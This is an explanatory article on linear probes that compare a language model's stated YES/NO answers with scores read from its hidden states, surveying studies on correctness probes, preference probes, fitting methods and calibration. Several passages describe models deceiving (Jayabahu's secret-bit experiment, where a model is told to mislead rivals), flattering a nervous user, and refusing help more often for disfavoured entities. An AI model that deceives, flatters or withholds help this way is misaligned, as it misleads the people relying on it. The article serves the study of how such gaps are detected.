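# Linear probes for detecting gaps between a language model's outputs and its internal preferences

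## What does it mean for a model to favour one answer and state another?

A language model computes its answer to a question in many steps, and anyone with a copy of the model can read the intermediate numbers. A linear probe is a simple formula that turns some of those numbers into a score for or against an answer. Sometimes the score favours one answer and the model gives another. Researchers look for these gaps to find errors, evasions and biases that are not visible in the answer itself. What they can conclude from a gap depends on what they built the probe to predict, which varies more between studies than the titles suggest.

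*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a language model was asked whether Sting is a police officer. The model answered "yes", giving it a probability of 0.70 against 0.20 for "no". But a linear probe on the model's internal state favoured "no", putting the probability that "yes" is correct at only 0.1. Sting is a musician who sang in a band named the Police, which may explain the model's answer.

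### How a model arrives at YES or NO

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at each position using only the vectors at that position and earlier ones. The vector at one layer and one position is a hidden state. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) uses the example "Mike Trout plays for the". Only the hidden states at the last word can carry information from the whole phrase, so the model predicts the next word from there.

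The final layer is special because the model converts its hidden state directly into scores for the next token. For every token in its vocabulary the model stores a vector of output weights. Multiplying the hidden state by those weights, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives the token's score, known as its logit. A standard formula then turns all the logits into probabilities. For a YES/NO question only one difference matters. With h for the final hidden state and w for the output weights of each answer:

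m = (w_YES − w_NO) · h

The difference in brackets is the answer direction, and m is the logit margin. The ratio of the two probabilities is e^m, so in the Sting case, where the ratio is 0.70 to 0.20, the margin is about 1.25 in favour of "yes". Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) explain in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that if the model may output only YES or NO and takes the more likely one, the sign of m determines the answer. Anything else the model has computed can affect that forced choice only by changing m. In free text, the sign of m does not always determine the answer, because the model may write neither word.

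A linear probe has nearly the same form. It multiplies a weight vector by a hidden state and adds an offset. The output weights are part of the model, but a researcher fits the probe's weights to labelled examples and can take the hidden state from any layer. Liu and colleagues used the final layer and labelled each question-and-answer pair as correct or incorrect. Their probe used the hidden state after a candidate answer had been added to the prompt, whereas the model's probabilities come from the state just before the answer, so the two used different vectors even at the same layer.

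Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half the conclusions did follow, and the other half had a single edit that made the inference invalid. The model answered YES every time. A probe on a middle layer, fitted to predict whether the conclusion was valid, reached an AUROC of 0.964 on logical structures that were not used to fit it. AUROC, a common measure of probe performance, is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. It depends only on the order of the scores and not on the cut-off, so a high value is compatible with scores that all fall on the YES side.

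Fine-tuning is further training for a model that has already learned to predict text, typically to make it produce responses that people rate highly. It changes the model's weights, so the same prompt produces different hidden states afterwards, and a probe fitted before fine-tuning may no longer work on them.

Confident contradictions like the Sting case were uncommon when Liu and colleagues compared probes with outputs in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions. The probes were more accurate, sometimes barely (62.5% against 61.8% for GPT-J on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions from web searches) and sometimes by a lot (71.0% against 50.4% on CREAK, a set of true and false claims). But in most disagreements, either the probe or the model had low confidence. Only CREAK produced many cases in which the model was confidently wrong and the probe confidently right, and the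 probe also made many errors of its own there. Much of the probes' advantage came from better-calibrated probabilities, which is not very surprising because the probes were trained on labelled answers, while the models answered without any examples.

### Four things called an internal preference

The simplest candidate definition of what a model "internally prefers" is the option with the higher output probability. Applying this definition requires access to the probabilities but no fitting.

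A correctness probe predicts which answer is right. Its labels come from facts about the world or from logic, not from the model's own choices. Liu et al. and Villuri et al. both fitted such probes.

A choice probe predicts what a model picks. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, repeatedly choose which of two tasks to carry out, and fitted a probe to the results.

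The step between the choices and that probe is a fitted utility, which assigns each option a number so that options with higher numbers win more of the paired choices. A utility summarises behaviour and doesn't involve hidden states. It can also mix preference with belief. A model that recommends a medical test may rate the disease as likely, or may rate a missed diagnosis as very harmful, and the recommendation alone doesn't show which. To separate the two, Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, ask the model for its probabilities as well as its choice, then work out which weighting of the possible errors would best explain the choices given those probabilities.

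The four can differ. Suppose a nervous user asks a model whether an essay is ready to submit, YES or NO. The essay contains a serious factual error, so the correct answer is NO.

| Measure | Source | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Output probability | Logit margin on this prompt | YES |
| Correctness probe | Hidden state on this prompt, weights fitted to correct answers | NO |
| Fitted utility | Many earlier choices between candid and flattering replies | NO |
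| Choice probe | Hidden state on this prompt, weights fitted to those earlier choices | YES |

The model's hidden state contains some information about the error, which the correctness probe detects. The utility favours NO because the model usually chose candour over flattery in earlier trials. The choice probe was trained on those same trials, but it reads the current hidden state, which the user's nervousness has shifted towards reassurance. An analyst would therefore report a gap when using the correctness probe but not when using the choice probe, even though the question and answer are the same.

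Gilg and colleagues observed such a shift when they gave Gemma an evil persona. Their choice probe, which they had fitted without any persona prompt, scored harmful tasks above benign ones, reversing its usual order.

A model does not necessarily favour the correct answer. Gilg and colleagues distinguish descriptive representations from evaluative ones. A model may represent an ice cream as cold, which is descriptive, or as good, which is evaluative. Representing an answer as correct is descriptive. Many questions of preference, such as which of two charities deserves a donation, have no correct answer. Where a correct answer exists, a model can encode it while something else, such as a habit of agreeing, determines its output.

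In practice, the two kinds of probe overlap. Gilg and colleagues ran their choice probe on true and false statements about which both models answered correctly, and it separated the true statements from the false ones by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. A direction fitted to task choices therefore also carries a good deal of information about truth, and treating either probe as a clean substitute for the other would be rash.

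### Do models have consistent preferences at all?

This distinction would not matter if models chose at random. The most direct evidence that they do not comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five frontier models from two unnamed providers. They asked each model which of two entities it preferred, for every pair among 72, and computed a ranking from the answers. They also asked each model to rank 36 of the entities directly. The two rankings agreed closely, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92 (1.0 would be perfect agreement). When asked to rank alphabetically instead, the models did so almost perfectly, and those rankings were unrelated to their preferences.

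The team then tested in separate queries whether the preferences predict behaviour. When a user asked which of two entities to donate to, the models' advice followed their preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. These correlations are strong, but the task was close to the original one, with the same pairs and scoring and "prefer" replaced by "donate to". The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have made the models more willing to rely on their own rankings.

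Refusals are better evidence of preference, because nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing. In all five models, getting a usable answer to the donation question took more attempts for less-preferred entities, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Three of the models gave the user's personal decision as the reason in 51% to 61% of refusals involving the least-preferred entities, compared with 96% to 99% for the most-preferred.

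The models' preferences did not consistently affect their performance. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers to reading-comprehension questions from BoolQ would earn money for a particular entity. Two models did slightly better for entities they preferred, with a difference of less than one percentage point between the most and least preferred. One model showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no relationship. On longer tasks that require tools, 53 from a general benchmark and 16 hacking challenges, no model showed a significant effect. These agentic tests compared only each model's five most and five least preferred entities, and the researchers caution that they could have missed small effects. They also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, and think the preferences probably reflect associations learned in training rather than goals the models pursue.

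*Do LLMs Have Desires?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that paired choices cannot show whether a preference motivates anything. People show that they value something by working for it, and a choice between two options on a page gives no opportunity for that. On this view, the BoolQ and agentic results are the relevant evidence, and they are weak. A choice probe may therefore measure something stable but be a poor guide to how hard a model will work.

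Preferences also vary between settings. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences from standard questionnaire-style tasks with preferences inferred from strategic games. Every model gave environmental outcomes a high weight in the questionnaires and a much lower one in the games. Small changes in wording affect choices too. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt framed the purchase as pleasure instead of function. A utility fitted to many choices averages over such effects, so its value depends on which prompts were included.

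### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish what people say they prefer from what their choices reveal, and several groups have applied this distinction to language models. A model's stated preference is the principle it endorses when asked in general terms, and its revealed preference is the one its choices in concrete cases imply. Both are outputs, so researchers can detect a gap between them without a probe. Such a gap is different from one between an output and a hidden state.

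Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, wrote 23 general questions and several concrete variants of each. One general question asks whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about occupations. In one of its variants, a nurse walks into the room and the model has to fill in "she" or "he". For each principle, Gu and colleagues estimated how often the model follows it when asked the general question and how often when given the variants, then took the absolute difference. The average difference was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, on a scale from 0 to 1.

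Those numbers are large, but they are hard to interpret because a forced choice produces an apparent preference even when the model has none. In the nurse question, a model inclined to avoid the stereotype can't do so in a single answer, because "they" is not an option.

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) measured how the answers a model is allowed to give affect the agreement between its stated preferences and its decisions. The study compared 24 models' stated rankings of 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, with the rankings implied by their decisions in 3,000 dilemmas. When models had to choose in both settings, agreement varied widely from model to model. Allowing "equal" and "it depends" for the stated preferences raised agreement markedly; for Llama-3.1-405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the dilemmas allowed those answers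 too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

This happens because Mahajan and colleagues drop the neutral answers before they compute a ranking. Among the stated preferences, this removes the comparisons on which a model has no firm view, and the remaining ones predict its decisions better. In the dilemmas, many models choose the neutral answer so often that too few decisions remain to rank 16 values. So the size of the gap, and even whether one exists, depends largely on the answer options.

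A model that gives a neutral answer may still have a preference. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested for social bias in two ways. They asked about one group at a time (should the school hire Mary?) and forced a comparison (Mary or James?). They scored bias from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning parity. On most benchmarks, the one-at-a-time questions gave gender scores that barely exceeded 0.1 in either direction. Forced comparisons on one set of stereotyped sentences gave scores of 0.51 to 0.82. Adding a neutral option reduced the number of definite answers, but those that remained were still highly skewed. Some models wrote that they were choosing at random, but their choices were far from uniform.

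These findings are compatible with those of Mahajan and colleagues, because a model's few definite choices can lean heavily to one side and still fail to reproduce the ranking of values it states in the abstract. Both results matter for probes because a logit margin and a probe's score almost always have a sign, even when the model would have answered "it depends" if allowed. In that case, a mismatch between the two signs may be due only to chance.

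### Levinstein and Herrmann's objection

Levinstein and Herrmann, both philosophers, argue that a correctness probe's success on new questions does not show that it has found what the model believes. They start with an experiment in which they rebuilt an earlier probe by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (a small neural network, not a linear probe) on the model LLaMA 30b. Reading the last layer, the probe classified scientific statements with 82.6% accuracy. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 40.8%, below chance. Adding the original statements and some other negations to the training data raised it only to 52.6%, so the probe had not learned to detect truth.

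Levinstein and Herrmann concede that better training data would help with negation, but their deeper worry is about labels. Researchers can label only statements whose truth is settled, and for those statements truth coincides with many other properties, such as being both true and commonly believed, or both true and easy to verify online. A probe that tracked one of these properties instead of truth would pass every test the researchers could set, but fail on the contested questions they wanted it for.

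A probe trained without labels can also track something other than truth. Contrast-consistent search, a method by Collin Burns and colleagues, trains a probe only to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one and stay away from 0.5. But the probabilities of any proposition and its negation add up to one, including those of "the statement is true and commonly believed" and its negation. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method, the probes met the requirement well but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. At two of the three layers, the probes had mostly learned to detect which sentences contained a negation.

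Even a perfectly accurate probe can extract information from a hidden state that the model does not use in the way the probe does. Suppose your uncle's advice about share prices is always wrong. You could forecast prices very well by reversing what he says. Your forecasts would depend entirely on his advice, but they would not be his opinions, and he would not buy shares according to them.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for treating a model's internal representation as a belief, each a matter of degree. The readings should be accurate where the model can be expected to know the answer. They should be coherent, so that rephrasing a sentence doesn't change its score and negating it reverses the score. The same method of reading should work across subjects, which the paper calls uniformity. Finally, the model must use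 the representation in producing its output, which researchers can test by altering the hidden state and checking how the output changes.

For a choice probe, accuracy has to mean predicting the model's choices, since a preference is neither true nor false. The model's own choices serve as labels, even on contested topics. But a probe might predict those choices from a task's topic, or from how harmful it sounds, without detecting anything the model uses to choose. Gilg and colleagues checked for this by fitting the same kind of probe to a separate model that only encodes text, and the probes on Gemma and Qwen predicted choices better. That is evidence against the simplest version of this concern, though a text encoder may capture less about a task than a larger chat model does.

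Unlike a correctness probe, a choice probe is trained only to match the model's choices, so when it disagrees with one, the natural first guess is that the probe is wrong. Claiming that the model favoured the other answer therefore requires evidence from outside the probe, such as the model's choices between the same options in other settings.

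## How does a fixed direction turn a hidden state into a preference score?

The arithmetic of a linear probe fits on one line. With h for the hidden state, w for the probe's weights and b for its offset, the score is

s = w · h + b

A positive score counts as YES and a negative one as NO. Fitting methods differ in how they choose w and b and in which labels they need. The labels determine whether s is a preference score or a score for something else, such as correctness or harmfulness.

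### From labelled examples to a flag

A researcher starts with labeled examples, ideally ones that differ in little except the label. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted probes to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones, using 450 prompts from the public test set XSTest. Its safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words, so the set includes both "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" Without such pairs, a probe could do well just by detecting alarming words.

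The researcher then runs the model on every example and saves the hidden state at a chosen layer and token position. In Qwen2.5-14B, one of the models Tsatsos used, a hidden state has 5,120 entries. A fitting method computes w and b from the saved states and their labels, without changing the language model. To score a new case, the researcher runs the model again, takes the hidden state from the same layer and position, and computes s.

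The last step is to compare the score with the model's stated answer. In a forced choice, the sign of the logit margin gives the stated answer. In free text, someone has to sort the answers into YES, NO and neither, and those sorted as "neither" can't be checked for disagreement with the probe.

Suppose hidden states had only three entries, and a model reaches h = (2, −1, 0.5) in its final layer when asked a YES/NO question. If the answer direction is (1, 0.5, 0), the logit margin is

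m = (2 × 1) + (−1 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0) = 1.5

so the model answers YES, with a probability of 82% against 18% for NO. A probe on the same hidden state has w = (−0.5, 1, 1) and b = 0.8. Its score is

s = (2 × −0.5) + (−1 × 1) + (0.5 × 1) + 0.8 = −0.7

The sigmoid function, sigmoid(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), converts a score into a probability, here 33% for YES. The margin is positive and the score is negative, so the researcher flags the case as an output-probe gap.

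The two directions in this example are perpendicular, so a hidden state can move along the answer direction without changing the probe's score. Adding (1, 0.5, 0) to h raises the margin to 2.75 and makes the model more confident of YES, but s stays at −0.7. If w pointed the same way as the answer direction, only the offset could make the two signs differ. The offset also matters when the directions are perpendicular. With b = 1.6, the same hidden state and direction would give a score of 0.1, and the researcher would not flag the case.

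Flagging every difference in sign is the simplest rule, but it treats a score of −0.7 like a score of −7. A stricter rule might flag a YES only when the probe gives it a probability below 20% (a score below about −1.39), so it would not flag the worked case.

It makes sense to be strict because the probe can be wrong more often than the model. Suppose a model answers 95% of YES/NO questions correctly, a correctness probe gets 90% right, and their errors are unrelated. Over 1,000 questions, they will disagree about 140 times, with the model wrong in about 45 of those cases and the probe wrong in about 95.

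A cut-off that works on the training examples may work badly on other data. At the usual cut-off of zero, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of 1,319 prompts from another benchmark that sound harmful but are benign. Raising the cut-off would reduce these false alarms, but the probes would then miss more harmful requests. If researchers know the share of positive cases in advance, they can set the cut-off so that the same share of cases scores above it. Villuri and colleagues did this for the logit margin by setting the cut-off at the median, since half of the conclusions in their data were valid.

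### Fitting the direction

The simplest method averages the hidden states of the positive examples and subtracts the average of the negative ones:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) applied this method to true and false statements and called the result a mass-mean probe. They first subtracted the overall mean from every hidden state, so the probe needs no offset. If there are as many true examples as false ones, this puts the cut-off halfway between the two averages.

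The difference of means can classify poorly when the hidden state encodes another feature along an overlapping direction. For example, a state might have two entries, where truth adds t to the first (1 for true statements and −1 for false ones) and an unrelated feature, such as the topic, adds f to both. The state is (t + f, f). The class averages differ by (2, 0), so a probe along that direction measures t + f and makes mistakes when f is large. The direction (1, −1) measures (t + f) − f, which equals t.

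Marks and Tegmark also describe a correction for such interference, a classical technique called linear discriminant analysis. It sets w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together within each class. They use this correction only when the new data come from the same source as the training data, because the unrelated features may vary differently in data from other sources.

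Logistic regression arrives at a similar direction by optimising predictions. It sets

P(YES) = sigmoid(w · h + b)

and adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. Each example costs −log of the probability that the probe gives to its correct label. The worked case would cost 0.40 if its label were NO and 1.10 if it were YES. The labels are simply ones and zeros, so the same method can produce a correctness probe, a harm probe or a choice probe.

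In the two-entry example, logistic regression would find a direction close to (1, −1), although truth enters the state along (1, 0). Marks and Tegmark count this tilt as a weakness because they want the direction along which the model represents truth. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) draws a related distinction between methods that use the geometry of the hidden states, which include mass-mean probes, and methods that only try to predict the labels, which include logistic regression. A probe for flagging gaps only needs to predict the labels, so the tilt does no harm as long as the unrelated feature keeps behaving as it did in training. The tilt matters more when researchers want to steer a model.

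A preference is a comparison, and the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired contests, uses comparisons directly. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Llamas Really Think?*, built a probe on it. They gave a model prompts such as "What's more positive: sad or happy?" and recorded a hidden state for each of the two words, using the last token if a word had several. With h_A and h_B for those states, the probe predicts

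P(A over B) = sigmoid(w · (h_A − h_B))

and the fitting procedure chooses the w that makes the observed preferences most probable. For seven of the thirteen models, the observed preferences were the model's own answers, which makes the result a choice probe. For the other six, Tang and colleagues took the labels from word lists written by people, with happy on the positive list and sad on the negative one. Those probes predict a human judgement, and a disagreement between one of them and its model would mean something different.

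Regression on fitted utilities splits the work into two stages. The first turns many choices into one number per option. Gilg and colleagues used a Thurstonian model, in which the value of option i varies from one choice to the next around an average μ_i, with a spread σ_i. The chance of choosing i over j is

P(i over j) = Φ((μ_i − μ_j) / √(σ_i² + σ_j²))

where Φ gives the area under a bell curve up to a point. If the utilities differ by exactly the combined spread in the denominator, the model should choose i about 84% of the time. Before using such utilities for anything else, it makes sense to check that they predict choices that played no part in the fit. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), all 28 sets of utilities passed the required 85% accuracy on held-out pairs.

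In the second stage, Gilg and colleagues ran each task through the model by itself and fitted w · h + b to its utility. Their method, ridge regression, minimises the squared errors plus a penalty on large weights:

Σ (μ_i − w · h_i − b)² + α‖w‖²

The probe was fitted on 4,000 tasks, with another 1,000 used to choose α and a further 1,000 to test the probe. It can score any single task, including tasks the model has never had to choose between. But the zero point of a utility is arbitrary, since adding 10 to every utility leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so a positive score doesn't mean that the model likes a task. To look for a gap, the researcher has to score both tasks in a choice and check whether the model chose the one with the higher score.

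Contrast pairs put the two possible answers into otherwise identical prompts. In Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, a model reads two texts, followed by a sentence stating that the better one is Choice 1. It then reads the same thing again with Choice 2 at the end. Most of what the hidden states encode about the texts is common to both versions and cancels when the researcher subtracts one state from the other. What is left includes the difference between the tokens "1" and "2", which has nothing to do with the texts. To remove it, Maiya and colleagues subtract the average state of all the "1" versions from each "1" state, do likewise for the "2" versions, and fit a logistic regression to the differences:

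P(Choice 1) = sigmoid(w · (h̃₁ − h̃₂))

The tildes mark the centred states. Human raters supplied the labels for evaluating texts, and the model's own choices play no part in the fit, so the score predicts what people would prefer. Centring also forces the average score over the dataset to zero, which is reasonable if each choice is correct about half the time. If Choice 1 were correct 90% of the time, the probe would need an offset.

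Maiya and colleagues also have a version that needs no labels. They take the direction along which the centred differences vary most (the first principal component) and assume that this variation reflects the model's judgement.

The idea of using contrast pairs without labels goes back to Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their contrast-consistent search answers each question both ways, centres the two sets of hidden states, and applies sigmoid(w · h̃ + b) to each state. This gives p₊, the probability that the YES version is true, and p₋, the probability that the NO version is. The method then chooses w and b to minimise the average of

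(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to one, and the second keeps them away from 0.5. If p₊ is 0.9 and p₋ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The final probability of YES is the average of p₊ and 1 − p₋, which is 0.85 in the first example.

This loss does not determine which end of the direction means YES. Flipping the signs of w and b swaps true and false in every answer, and the resulting answers are equally consistent. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues tried both assignments on each test set and kept the more accurate one, which requires labels. Measured this way, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels.

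The larger difficulty is that truth may not be the most prominent feature left after centring, as *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out. Researchers are still developing the method. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) applies it to 16 models, using matched harmful and safe statements, and checks whether the models' internal representations remain consistent when a statement's polarity is reversed.

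### Why a probe fitted on differences also scores single options

The Bradley-Terry probe only ever sees differences during fitting, but its formula splits into two parts:

w · (h_A − h_B) = w · h_A − w · h_B

Each part is a score for one option. With the weights from the worked example, an option with state (1, 2, 0) scores 1.5 and one with state (2, 1, 1) scores 1.0. The difference is 0.5, which gives a 62% probability that the first option is preferred. Subtracting the states first gives (−1, 1, −1), and its dot product with w is also 0.5. The formula has no offset because an offset common to both options would cancel.

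A linear probe therefore can't show whether a model stores preferences as comparisons or as separate values. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) tested two probes on pairs of chatbot replies, one of which a person had preferred. A probe fitted on differences between the two replies picked the preferred one in 61.5% of pairs. A probe fitted on one reply at a time, which then ranked each pair by its two scores, did so in 60.8%, a difference within the margin of error. An earlier version of the paper had found a much larger difference and concluded that the model encodes preference as a comparison, but Kirin has withdrawn that evidence.

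Scores for single options still need careful interpretation. Accuracy fell to 54.9% when Kirin's second probe labeled each reply as preferred or rejected without comparing its score with the other reply's. Subtracting the scores of two replies to the same request removes much of what their shared conversation contributes, but scores from different conversations don't have this common baseline.

The formula scores each option from a single hidden state, but if both options appear in one prompt, the later option's state can also carry information about the earlier one. An option's score may therefore change depending on which option it is compared with. Across three prompts, A could score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A, which would be impossible if each option had one fixed state.

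The order of the options can also mislead the fit. If the preferred option always comes first in the training data, a probe can succeed by detecting position. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) enter each difference between a chosen and a rejected response twice, once as it is with label 1 and once with its sign reversed and label 0. This prevents the offset from favouring one side. Where the options share a prompt, the researcher also has to swap them in the prompt. In Kirin's paper, a nonlinear evaluator that compares two replies was right in 94.9% of pairs when the preferred reply came first, but in only 19.2% when it came second.

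### Token position, scaling and normalisation

The most natural place to read a hidden state is the end of the prompt, just before the model answers, because the probe and the answer are then based on the same text. One token later, the hidden state also contains the answer, so a probe may only detect what the model has just written.

Gilg and colleagues compared several positions near the end of the prompt. In Gemma, the marker that closes the user's turn and the two tokens after it gave almost the same results, with correlations less than 0.01 apart. Averaging over all the tokens of the task did visibly worse. Other studies average over a fixed number of tokens at the end, such as the last 8 for Tsatsos and the last 384 for Kirin. In an earlier version of the paper, Kirin cut off the end of long conversations instead of the beginning, which removed the replies the probes were supposed to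 compare and made the two inputs identical in 7.7% of held-out pairs. Researchers must also choose a layer, usually by comparing accuracy on held-out examples.

Many researchers standardise the hidden states before fitting. They subtract each entry's average over the training examples and divide by its standard deviation, so that entries with large values don't dominate. Without standardising, an entry with large values needs only a small weight to influence the score, so regularisation, the penalty on large weights that appears as α in the ridge formula, has little effect on it. Both practices are common. Tsatsos and Villuri and colleagues standardise, while Kirin and Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, fit their probes to the raw values.

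Some penalty on large weights is usually necessary. Tsatsos fitted between 3,584 and 5,120 weights to at most 450 prompts. With so few examples, some direction will almost always separate the labels perfectly, even if they were assigned at random. Logistic regression could then keep improving its fit by making the weights larger, which pushes every probability towards 0% or 100%. The penalty stops this, but the probe's confidence then depends partly on how strong the penalty is. Halving w and b in the worked example leaves the verdict at NO but moves the probability of YES from 33% to 41%. Anyone who flags cases by confidence should check on held-out examples that about a third of the cases given a 33% probability of YES are actually labelled YES.

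The strength of the penalty, α, may have little effect on accuracy. Gilg and colleagues obtained correlations of 0.865, 0.870 and 0.862 with α ranging from 1,000 to about 21,500. The fitted direction can be more sensitive, since according to *RAPTOR* (2026) the strength of the penalty affects how stable the direction is as well as how well it predicts. Randomness in the fitting procedure is a smaller concern. Tang and colleagues note that their loss is convex, so an optimiser cannot get stuck at a suboptimal solution, and repeated fits to the same data should agree.

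At the final layer, a model normalises the hidden state before applying its output weights. Most current open models do this by dividing the state by its root-mean-square size and then multiplying each entry by a stored factor. The formula for the logit margin holds only for the normalised state, and the worked example assumed a state that was already normalised. For a state taken before normalisation, each entry of the answer direction must be multiplied by the corresponding factor, or the margin can have the wrong sign.

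A probe can read the hidden state before or after normalisation, and the choice can change its score. Doubling a state before normalisation has practically no effect on the model's output, because the division cancels it. But it would affect a probe that reads the state before normalisation. In the worked example, doubling h would change the score from −0.7 to −2.2 and the probability of YES from 33% to 10%. Maiya and colleagues read the state just before the final normalisation, whereas Kirin reads it just after.

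### What "fixed" commits the user to

Keeping a probe fixed means using the same w, b, layer, token position, side of the normalisation step and cut-off. The averages and standard deviations from the training data must also stay the same, which is easy to overlook. Suppose a new system prompt adds (0, 1, 0) to every hidden state. The worked case would then score 0.3 instead of −0.7, changing the probe's classification from NO to YES. If the researcher recomputed the averages on the new prompts, the shift would disappear and the classification would return to NO. But a researcher who does this assumes that the shift is unrelated to the answer, which may be what they want to test. Tsatsos kept the original averages and standard deviations when applying probes to new versions of a model.

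The fixed direction w also depends on the training examples, so the one a study uses is one of several it could have obtained. Gilg and colleagues refitted their Gemma probe five times, leaving out one source of tasks each time. When they left out Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, the utilities of the remaining tasks hardly changed (a correlation of 0.931 with the originals), but the new direction was about 45 degrees from the old one. The two directions are still similar, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would be nearly perpendicular.

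The alternative is to refit the probe for every prompt or model version. Refitting tests whether some direction can still predict the labels, while freezing tests whether the old direction still does, and the two can give opposite results. In an experiment by Jayabahu, Llama-3.1-8B receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and instructions to reveal it to allies and deceive rivals. Jayabahu fits probes to predict the true bit, using only conversations with allies. Under one version of the system prompt, a refitted probe and a frozen probe fitted under a different prompt both classified new ally conversations perfectly. When both were tested on the same conversations with rivals, the refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080, almost a complete reversal, and the frozen probe had 0.986. Someone who saw only the refitted result might have concluded that the new prompt had reversed the model's internal representation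 of the truth.

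## How much of the gap is already visible in the output probabilities?

At the final layer, a probe and a forced answer can come from the same hidden state, and a little algebra then limits how they can disagree. Write d for the answer direction, so that the logit margin is m = d · h. The weights of any probe split into a multiple of d and a remainder r that is perpendicular to it:

w = c d + r

Substituting this into the formula for the score gives

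s = c m + r · h + b

If r is zero and c is positive, the probe points exactly along the answer direction and ranks all cases in the same order as the margin m. The probe score and m then differ in sign only when m lies between 0 and −b/c, and this gap comes from a misplaced threshold. If r is not zero, the probe also responds to parts of the hidden state that have no effect on m, so it can rank the cases differently. Every gap at the final layer comes from a misplaced threshold, a different direction, or both.

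This matters in practice because the margin equals log P(YES) − log P(NO). Anyone who can see the output probabilities can move the threshold, but using a different direction requires access to hidden states. Villuri and colleagues apply the distinction to models whose answers carry no information about the truth. They measure how well the margin and a probe each rank the cases, which gives three possible diagnoses:

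| Diagnosis | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | What would repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | Moving the threshold |
| Concealed | About 0.5 | High | Reading the hidden states |
| Absent | Low | Low | Neither |

"Concealed" here means that some direction separates right answers from wrong ones, but the answer direction does not capture it. The term does not imply intent. A model can be partly miscalibrated and partly concealed if the margin ranks the cases well but the probe ranks them better.

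### A misplaced threshold in a small model

The 0.6B model that answered YES to all 1,200 logic questions was mostly miscalibrated. Its output probabilities ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones most of the time. The margin of YES over NO had an AUROC of 0.887, compared with 0.964 for the correctness probe on layer 18. But every margin was positive, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model answered YES even when the conclusion was invalid.

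Villuri and colleagues raised accuracy from 50% to 81% by fitting a single number, the margin above which an answer counts as YES. They fitted this cut-off on 29 of the 30 logical structures in their data, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every structure. The fitted cut-off was about 2.93, which corresponds to a 95% probability of YES in a forced choice, so NO was the better guess even when the model gave YES a probability of 93%. Setting the cut-off at the median margin, which needs no fitting, worked equally well.

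The probe classified 89.8% of the conclusions correctly, so moving the threshold closed 31 of the 40 percentage points between the model's answers and the probe's. This roughly matches the AUROCs. If the scores for valid and invalid conclusions form two bell curves of equal width, the best possible accuracy is about 80% with an AUROC of 0.887 and about 90% with 0.964. The remaining nine points come from the difference between the answer direction and the probe's direction. The averages for valid and invalid conclusions were 1.72 standard deviations apart along the answer direction and 2.28 along the probe's.

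In larger models of the same family, the probe's advantage nearly disappeared:

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free text | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced choice | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, after moving the threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

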